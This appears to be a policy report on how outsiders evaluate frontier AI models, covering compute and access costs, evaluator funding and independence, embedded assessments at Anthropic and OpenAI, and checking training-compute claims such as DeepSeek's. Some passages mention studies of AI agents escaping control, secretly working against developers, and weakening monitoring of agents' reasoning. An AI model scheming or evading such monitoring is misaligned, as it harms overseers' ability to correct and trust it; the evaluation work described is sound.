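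Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which makes them faster, but the servers normally still have to hold all the weights. The evaluator could compress each weight to half a byte, which would shrink the model to 525 gigabytes and let it fit on one server. But compression can change a model's answers, so the developer could reasonably object that the evaluator had tested a different model. Newer chips have more memory, which may make compression unnecessary.

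Fine-tuning needs more memory if the evaluator adjusts every weight. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per weight, or 16.8 terabytes for this model, which requires at least 27 of the eight-chip servers. Evaluators can often avoid this by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. When the model is closed, the developer can offer fine-tuning as a paid service on its own chips, so the evaluator needs permission and money but no hardware of its own.

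Studying a model's internal activity takes little more computing than running it, at least for simple methods such as probes. But it requires white-box access, which the developer of a closed model has to provide on its own servers.

Repeating a frontier model's training is far more expensive. SB 53's threshold is 10^26 operations. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, and spends 40 percent of its capacity on useful work, would take about 70 million hours to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips would take more than nine months and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. An evaluator would also need the developer's data and code. Most questions about training need only a smaller experiment, such as repeating one stage without the suspect examples.

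Better access can reduce the computing a check needs. For example, an evaluator looking for a rare answer needs less computing if they can see the model's log-probabilities. More computing, however, rarely makes up for missing access. Charnock and colleagues point out that repeating an evaluation requires continued access to the same model after a newer one replaces it. If a developer withdraws a closed model, outsiders can't test it again, however much money or hardware they have.

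In every row of the table, the developer of a closed model decides whether the check can happen, unless it has already released the model or published a proof. If the developer refuses, paying for chips would achieve nothing.

| Type of check | Computing needed | Access needed | Use of the checker's own chips if the weights are withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify a formal proof | An ordinary computer | The published proof and statement | None needed |
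| Repeat a score on a released model | Paid calls, from cents to tens of dollars per task | A public account and full details of the test | None |
| Look for a dangerous ability before release | Paid calls, up to 100 million tokens or more per run | An early version without refusals or filters | None |
| Estimate a success rate of about 30% to within 5 points | About 320 long runs | The same version throughout, with high request limits | None |
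| Fine-tune to draw out an ability | Paid training on the developer's chips; for open weights, two or more servers in the example above | A fine-tuning service or the weights | None |
| Study internal activity | Little more than running the model; two servers in the example above | White-box access on the developer's servers, or the weights | None |
| Repeat the full training | About 70 million chip-hours at 10^26 operations | The training data, code and settings | Useful only if the developer supplies all three |

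## Who supplies the money and the computing, and can the checker stay independent?

Most independent tests of closed models run on the developer's own hardware, and the developer often gives the evaluator free tokens. The best-funded evaluators could now afford to buy their own. But they would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, interview staff or publish confidential evidence, so outside money makes them only partly independent.

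### What each group can spend or run

Academics have the least computing. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated satisfaction with their computing at three or lower out of five, and only 10 percent could use Nvidia's H100, then one of the leading AI chips. The sample is small, and newer chips are now available. The survey is also most relevant to work on open models, because a university team testing a closed model needs a budget for paid API calls rather than chips.

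Some non-profit evaluators have become much richer. CNBC reports that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The figures are not quite comparable because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. Still, the new money is far more than METR had expected to need. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million well in 2026.

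METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Investors have also put money into evaluation. Vals AI, a company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year.

Britain's AISI has unusually good access to chips for a government body. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, and it has priority on the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers. The largest of these, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If a model with about a trillion weights needs 16 chips, Isambard-AI could hold more than 300 copies of it. AISI would still need OpenAI to hand over the weights before it could run GPT-6 Astra there.

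Developers spend far more than the non-profits that test their models. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, put the capital expenditure of the top companies at $19 billion to $100 billion each. METR's $71 million is less than 0.4 percent of the lower figure. The gap matters most in hiring, because a developer can easily outbid a non-profit for the few people who know how to test its models.

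### Credits from the company under test

METR does not accept payment for evaluating models, but it says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators $400,000 in credits. That was about 3 percent of METR's contributions in 2024 and is less than 1 percent of its new commitments, so METR could probably have paid for the credits itself.

Only credits from the developer let evaluators run the exact model in question, including versions the public cannot buy, at a scale that would exhaust most research grants. But the developer decides how many tokens to give and can stop giving them. The requests also pass through its servers, so it may be able to see what the evaluator is looking for unless the two sides agree otherwise.

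METR said in a disclosure quoted by NPR that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". A developer could weaken this incentive by committing a fixed number of tokens before the work starts and giving up any right to withdraw them. The evaluator could then report bad news without losing anything in the current project, though it might still worry about not being invited back.

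### Public clusters

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended that governments fund computing for academics who test industry's claims. CalCompute, the public cluster in California's SB 53, is a version of that idea. The law provides for a 14-member consortium drawn from universities, national laboratories, labour organisations, public-interest groups and the technology field. They are to design a cluster that supports research for the public benefit and gives more people access to computing, and to place it within the University of California if possible.

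The Government Operations Agency must send the legislature the consortium's plan by 1 January 2027. The plan must survey the computing California has, estimate what the cluster would cost to build and run, and suggest who should fund and govern it. It must also propose a way to choose users and projects, so SB 53 leaves open whether safety evaluation will qualify to use the cluster.

SB 53 provides no money for CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, and the CalCompute section takes effect only once the legislature appropriates funds for it. Even if the consortium meets its deadline, it will deliver only a plan, so evaluators should not count on using CalCompute in early 2027. If the University of California hosts the cluster, it may accept private donations. Donations from companies whose models are being tested could make evaluators dependent on those companies, which public computing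 is supposed to prevent.

The US National AI Research Resource is further along. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024 to give American researchers time on government and company computers. Its early priorities included research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so safety evaluation fits its purpose. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society, which offered researchers a way to test closed models. The credits still come from a developer, but a developer has less opportunity to favour friendly researchers if a public agency chooses who receives them.

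The UK's AI Research Resource is open to academics and smaller companies as well as AISI. AISI has priority access, which makes safety testing an accepted use. The European equivalent, EuroHPC, is a partnership that runs supercomputers across the continent. It lets scientists use them for free and has separate programmes for start-ups that want to develop AI. A safety evaluation could qualify as research, but it would compete for computing time with projects that promise new products or discoveries.

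None of these clusters can run a closed model unless its developer installs the weights there, which developers have good security reasons to avoid. The clusters can still run the simulated networks and scoring software used to test it. A public cluster can run the whole evaluation of a model with public weights, such as Kimi K3, and the developer cannot interfere.

| Source of computing | Is safety evaluation eligible? | Can it be used to test closed models? | Who can end it? |
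|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's credits | Yes, within the agreed scope | Yes, including unreleased ones | The developer |
| CalCompute | Not yet decided | Only through the developer's servers | The legislature |
| National AI Research Resource | Yes | Through credits that developers donate | The US government; the donors |
| UK AI Research Resource | Yes; AISI has priority | Only through the developer's servers | The British government |
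| EuroHPC | As AI research, in competition with other projects | Only through the developer's servers | The EU and participating countries |
| Philanthropy | If the donor agrees | By buying calls, on the developer's terms | The donor; the developer |
| Government contract | Yes, if the contract is for testing | By buying calls, or by law in the EU | The government; the developer, outside the EU |

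Philanthropy and government contracts pay for staff as well as computing, whereas most clusters provide only computing. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support a profession. Contracts can last longer, but they make the evaluator dependent on a government, which may have its own reasons to want a model from one of its own companies to pass. Either source is better than payment from the developer, because the funder does not own the product being tested.

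### Who can say no

A developer can limit an evaluator's work even if it pays the evaluator nothing and the evaluator has a large endowment. SecureBio got four business days with Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, and had to reduce the scope of its tests. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, which states that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

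After a model is released, anyone can buy access to it under the developer's terms of service. A company that promises not to sue can still suspend a researcher whose requests look like an attack, so the researchers who signed the open letter of March 2024 wanted protection for their accounts as well as a legal safe harbour. They proposed that independent reviewers, rather than the company, decide which researchers qualify for protection.

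Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension may matter more than preventing lawsuits, because a change in copyright law would not restore a suspended account. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of AI research from the law against breaking digital locks. It concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over access, not from that law.

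The main objection to a safe harbour is that criminals could claim to be researchers. A company cannot easily tell a tester who asks for a working cyberattack from an attacker who wants one. Approving researchers in advance reduces this risk but excludes people without a university affiliation or a reputation, who sometimes find flaws that experts miss. A narrower promise would protect anyone who reports a flaw promptly and causes no harm, but it would help only after the fact. No version of a safe harbour gives researchers access to unreleased models.

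Some evaluators also need the developer's consent to publish. The best recent example of the possible drawbacks is METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and accepted tokens but no payment from Anthropic.

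METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The report also states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The contract let Anthropic remove any information that was not already public, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it.

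Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere is one of the risks METR worries about, but a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything about how it trains models.

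METR had more success with an earlier report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk that AI agents might escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies chose which confidential evidence METR could disclose, but the report states that they removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The subject may explain the difference, because the causes of rapid progress are more useful to a competitor than a description of weak monitoring.

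Anthropic did not control METR's conclusions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the two documents can see what METR believes and that it was willing to disagree with its host, but they have to trust METR for most of the reasons behind its view of Anthropic's speed. The public is then trusting an evaluator instead of a developer, which is an improvement only if the evaluator is competent and independent.

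### The lesson of Arthur Andersen

Financial auditing shows how an evaluator can lose its independence. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, was both auditor and consultant to the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen had ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

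The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the American-listed companies they audit. It also created a public board to inspect the auditors, funded by a levy on listed companies. The companies still choose and pay their auditors, although independent directors now have to supervise the choice. Lawmakers were mainly worried that auditors would be lenient with a company to keep its other business, which is a narrower concern than the lesson people often draw, that a company should never pay its own auditor.

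By that standard, Anthropic's first embedded evaluators raise a clear concern. In September, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside the company to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and another part of Accenture already has a deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the press releases about the evaluation did not mention the possible conflict. Even if Faculty's staff are entirely honest, a harsh report could lose Accenture a customer and make a product it promotes harder to sell.

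OpenAI's relationship with Goodfire is similar. Goodfire studies the internal activity of models and is one of four outside groups that OpenAI took on in November. Its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug models during training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire can do useful safety work on these terms, but if it later judged whether the models it had helped debug were safe, it would be partly checking its own work.

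Non-financial ties are harder to avoid. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Miles Brundage ran policy research at OpenAI before leading AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met. A rule against such ties would exclude most of the people who can do the work.

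### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access without settling the details. Anthropic said there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. It said it was paying Accenture because the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR and other non-profits planned to use their own funds.

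OpenAI published its expectations for safety assessors ten days after Altman's promise. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they covered four areas of work and seven principles. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers accept such delays because announcing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. That reason does not justify delaying a finding that, for example, a company ignored its own warnings.

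The arrangements OpenAI announced on 16 November differ by assessor. The table draws on Mother Jones, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and OpenAI's terms as Mowshowitz quotes them.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI supplies data, models and computing, and selects the staff whom Apollo may interview |
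| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward), and test its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within this run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal activity during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

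In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, notes that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

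Apollo also may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored an alert. If Apollo finds the alert and the managers' replies in the company's records, it can report them. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for a statement, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule stops an assessor from publishing rumours, but it also lets the company learn what its staff have been saying, and in a small team the company might guess who said it.

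The terms limit what OpenAI can redact and also protect some other freedoms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts and observing "cool off periods".

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what is investigated or give each assessor different terms. The criticism describes the pilot fairly, although different tasks need different access. The first reports will be a better test of the pilot's independence than the terms are. If they name the questions that OpenAI refused to answer, readers can judge how much the restrictions mattered.

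### Three dismissals

An embedded evaluator also depends on employees who explain what the records mean and where to look. This is why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in early October attracted so much attention. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he wrote that the company told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

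Mikita Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies, and he called the dismissal "pretextual", as KJZZ reports. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, wrote that remaining staff would conclude that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be dismissed next.

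OpenAI still says it fired the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company adds that an internal investigation found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. It declined to argue the details in public. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said the dispute concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety group.

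Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they have not seen it. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to help an evaluator may share more than the rules allow, and a company that wants to get rid of a critic may enforce those rules strictly.

Whoever is right, the case shows that outside evaluation needs clearer rules for the employees who help with it. They need to know in advance exactly what they may share with an evaluator, and someone other than their manager should decide whether they have broken the rules. Koivula and Tlaie had proposed a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Employees who help evaluators need similar protection. SB 53's whistleblower rules might cover some of them, but not for what they tell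 an evaluator such as METR.

### Pooled money

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they cite, that would be about $10 million to $50 million each, which they compare to the average audit fee of a large listed company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set standards for assessors, and rotate those who had worked with one company for a long time.

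At this rate, the smallest contribution would pay for the tokens in the Hugging Face investigation 25 times over. An assessor that angered one developer would keep its income, as long as that developer could not influence the fund. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to convene the founders and provide the initial funding, so the developers would help design the institution that checks them. Developers could also stop contributing to a voluntary fund if they disliked its assessors.

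A compulsory levy would solve the problem of companies leaving, though legislators would have to choose carefully what to charge it on. If they charged it only on capital expenditure, a developer that rented its computing would pay much less than one that built its own data centres, even if their models were equally dangerous. A levy on computing used or on revenue would avoid this. Under any formula, the levy could fund an assessor but would not require developers to give the assessor access.

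### Auditors whom the company does not choose

A regulator could go further and assign an auditor to each company. The best evidence for this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this at about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

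The experiment made all of these changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Rechecking may have been essential, and repeating an eleven-week study inside an AI company is much harder than measuring a chimney's emissions twice. Even so, the result is a strong reason to doubt systems like the one in Illinois, where from 2028 each developer will choose and pay its own auditor.

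The main objection to having a regulator assign auditors is that there are few to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Most of them specialise, so a random draw could send experts in biology to examine a company's cybersecurity. Rotating auditors and tightening the rules on conflicts of interest would each shrink the pool further. A regulator could limit the draw to suitable specialists, but it would need enough expertise to identify them, and it might face political pressure to pick a lenient one.

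Some existing schemes partly protect the checker's independence. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), and the European Commission can choose its own experts when it evaluates a model. In the United States, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill relies on independent verification organisations like those in California's SB 813. Fathom, which helped to draft the bill, wants the government to license these organisations. Freedman argues that without government oversight the organisations would depend on the large developers for revenue and might "start rubber-stamping stuff". But if developers can choose among the licensed organisations, they can still favour the most lenient.

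### Disclosing the conflict

The easiest remedy is for evaluators to disclose who paid them, what access they had, what personal ties they have to the company, and what the company removed from the report. Several organisations already do this under AEF-1, and it needs no new law. Much of what the public knows about the pressures on evaluators comes from such disclosures, including SecureBio's lost day and METR's interest in staying on good terms with developers.

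Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and readers may not know how much to discount a report because of it. Investors who distrust a company's auditor can sell their shares, but readers who distrust the only evaluation of an unreleased model have no other evaluation to consult. Disclosure would be more useful if developers had to let at least two evaluators with different funders test each model, because readers could then compare their findings.

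Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, suggested to CNBC that an auditor's independence could be tested by asking whether it would lose its business after an unfavourable report. A pooled fund or an assigned auditor could pass the financial part of that test. The auditor would also need a right of access that the developer could not withdraw after such a report. The EU has given its regulator that right, while in the United States even METR, with $71 million in commitments, still needs a developer's invitation.

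## Can a developer's claims be checked against the computing it used?

Outsiders can check some of a developer's claims by arithmetic, without the developer's invitation. Training a model takes a certain number of operations, and a chip can perform only a limited number per second, so a claim about how cheaply a company trained a model may be impossible. Outsiders can use the same arithmetic to help determine whether a law such as SB 53 covers a model, but it is of very little use in judging whether the model is safe.

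### Two ways to count operations

The European Commission (2025) describes two methods in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so that developers can work out whether they have crossed the AI Act's thresholds. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count.

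The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak achieved

Chips never reach their full speed during training, because they sometimes have to wait for data and for one another. The Commission assumes 50 percent of full speed in its worked examples, while Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent for the main training of some Chinese models. An outsider guessing this share could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

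### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known test of these methods came in December 2024, when DeepSeek (2024) reported that it had trained a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o in under two months on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips. Many people suspected that DeepSeek had used more computing than it reported.

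| Input | DeepSeek's figure | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token | Yes, because DeepSeek published the model |
| Training text | 14.8 trillion tokens | No |
| Chip time | 2.788 million H800 hours | No |

By the model method, training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Mistakenly using all 671 billion weights would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high.

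For the hardware method, 2.788 million hours is about 10 billion seconds. An H800 can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so at full speed the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek needed about a third of that, which is believable. But DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster. Epoch AI used the 8-bit speed and calculated that DeepSeek needed 23 percent of the peak. The share depends on which version of the H800 DeepSeek had. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* could only presume that it was the faster one, which would lower the share to about 17 percent.

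The calculation could have exposed a false claim. If DeepSeek had reported 400,000 chip-hours, even the faster chips running at full 8-bit speed could not have done the work in that time. But agreement between the two methods doesn't prove the claim, because the figures for text and chip time both came from DeepSeek. If the company had halved both figures in its report, the two methods would still have agreed.

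A model's performance is a rough third check. Some people were suspicious because V3 did better than Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had used about twice as much computing. Epoch AI attributes the difference to V3's better design and found no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported its costs.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. It stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips, but many commentators treated it as the cost of creating the model.

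Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, tried to estimate the larger cost in *DeepSeek Debates*. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

This estimate does not contradict DeepSeek's. The 2,048 chips in the V3 run would be about 4 percent of the 50,000, and the rest could have been used for research, for serving customers or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek and shares its chips. They could also have been used to train something that DeepSeek never mentioned. A count of a company's chips does not show how they were used. This count is also hard to check because it relies largely on SemiAnalysis's own data about chip supply.

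Outsiders disagree about which chips DeepSeek used. NSDPI (2025), a national security institute at the University of Virginia, wrote that V3 ran mainly on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and that the total computing remained unverified. But the institute also noted that A100s do not support the 8-bit format, which DeepSeek says it used to train V3. Either DeepSeek misdescribed its training method or the institute was wrong about the chips. An error by the institute seems more likely, because DeepSeek's account is detailed and its numbers are consistent with each other.

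Later in 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, had cost $294,000 to train on 512 H800s, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water*. That sum covers only the training added to V3, and the V3 run cost about 19 times as much.

*DeepSeek breaks through cost barrier in AI race* adds that all the training took 80 hours. But 512 chips running for 80 hours at $2 an hour would cost only $82,000. At that rate, $294,000 would pay for 147,000 chip-hours, or 12 days on 512 chips, so the 80 hours probably covered just one stage. The article also reports that DeepSeek admitted for the first time that it owned A100s, which it had used for early experiments with smaller models. Its published costs had therefore left out some of its computing, as DeepSeek had said they did.

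The R1 claim is harder to check than the V3 claim. R1 learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training rewards the better ones, so the amount of computing depends on how many answers it generates and how long they are. In January 2025, before the *Nature* paper, Epoch AI estimated that the main stage took 6.1 × 10^23 operations and cost about $1 million. To do that many operations in 147,000 hours, the chips would have had to run at more than three-quarters of the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI had assumed, far above the 23 percent in V3's training.

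The estimate and the claim are therefore hard to reconcile. Epoch AI took the number of answers from DeepSeek's earlier work and warned that this was its biggest source of uncertainty, so the estimate may well have been too high. Resolving the conflict would require DeepSeek's training records.

### Did any model cross California's line?

When SB 53 passed in September 2025, sources disagreed about whether any existing model exceeded its threshold of 10^26 operations. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) said outside analysts thought a few did, including recent models from OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* said none did and that the threshold was "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs.

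Epoch AI's estimates show that Brookings was wrong. Most of the estimates below come from Epoch's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, which runs to mid-2025. The Grok 4 figure comes from a later summary of Epoch's research.

| Model | Estimated operations | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 5 × 10^26 | Not given |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | High |
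| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low |

Epoch AI counts Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above California's threshold. Its estimate of Grok-3's training compute would have to be more than four times too high for the model to fall below that threshold. Other developers were not several orders of magnitude away either, since Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

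It is less clear whether OpenAI had crossed the threshold by then. GPT-4.5 was probably below it, but Epoch AI had no numerical estimate for reasoning models such as o3. Epoch AI gave a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, with the threshold in the middle.

These estimates are uncertain because the companies published so little. When Epoch AI doesn't know a model's size or training data, it often estimates the model's training compute from its test scores. When it tried this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator who relied on that estimate would have wrongly put the model over the EU's threshold of 10^25.

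There is no public estimate of the computing used to train the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so the public depends on each company's own count. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It had earlier projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, but a trend cannot show whether a particular developer has trained one.

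Even an honest count can be inexact. The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes that its error is no more than 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, just over the EU's threshold. Critics cited by Brookings fear that companies will deliberately stop just below a threshold, and outside estimates are far too rough to detect this.

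### Cloud records, chip sales and electricity

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long. Those figures supply most of the hardware formula, but not the share of peak speed the customer achieved, and they don't show what the work was for. A developer can also split its training between several clouds or, like DeepSeek, run mostly in its own data centres. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required cloud companies to identify customers who might be training large models, but SB 53 has no such rule.

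A regulator can use chip sales to work out the most computing a company could have used to train a model. Suppose a company owns 1,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second and reach 40 percent of that speed. It would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations, so a regulator could safely rule out that the company had trained a model with that much computing, provided that the company had not rented more chips.

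The largest companies have so much computing that knowing the total doesn't settle much about what they trained. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of the year. A run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 of them, and probably about half the stock for three months. He thought this would be "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed the chips to serve customers and run experiments. His argument makes a secret run of that size unlikely, but it is much weaker for a run of 10^26, which would need only about a twentieth of the stock for the same three months.

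Electricity use gives a similar clue. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, an illustrative figure that includes its share of the server and cooling, a three-month run of 10^26 operations would use about 45 megawatts. A power company would notice a new customer of that size. DeepSeek-V3's 2,048 chips would have used about 3 megawatts, which is easy to miss among other data centres. Electricity use also doesn't show whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, since the same chips may do both.

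These records are most useful together. If a company told a regulator that it had trained one model on 20,000 chips for three months, but its cloud bills showed 60,000 chips in constant use, an auditor could ask it to account for the other 40,000. The developer's own job logs might show what those chips were doing, provided that the developer could not alter them. An auditor could not tell from the bills or the meter what a hidden model could do.

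### Computing that the total leaves out

A correct total can still be a poor guide to a model's abilities, partly because somebody has to decide what to include. The European Commission's rules are unusually detailed:

| Use of computing | Does it count towards the EU threshold? |
|---|---|
| Main training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that change the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including examples that the developer throws away | Yes |
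| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one | No |
| Failed experiments and research that only taught the staff something | No |
| Safety evaluations | No |

SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it has no comparable list, so two developers could reach different totals for the same work.

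Outsiders can easily underestimate the computing used for reinforcement learning. An estimate based only on a model's size and the amount of text in its main training would omit this stage. Epoch AI would normally allow six operations per weight and token for this stage too, but it used eight for R1 because V3's unusual design makes generating long answers take more computing.

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, creates a bigger gap. DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 series to improve V3, and Patel and colleagues think some of its data also came from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later used about 800,000 examples to turn smaller models into reasoning models. A developer could spend 2 × 10^26 operations on a parent model and then train a capable smaller one with a hundredth of that. Under the EU's rules, the parent's computing would not count towards the smaller model's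 total.

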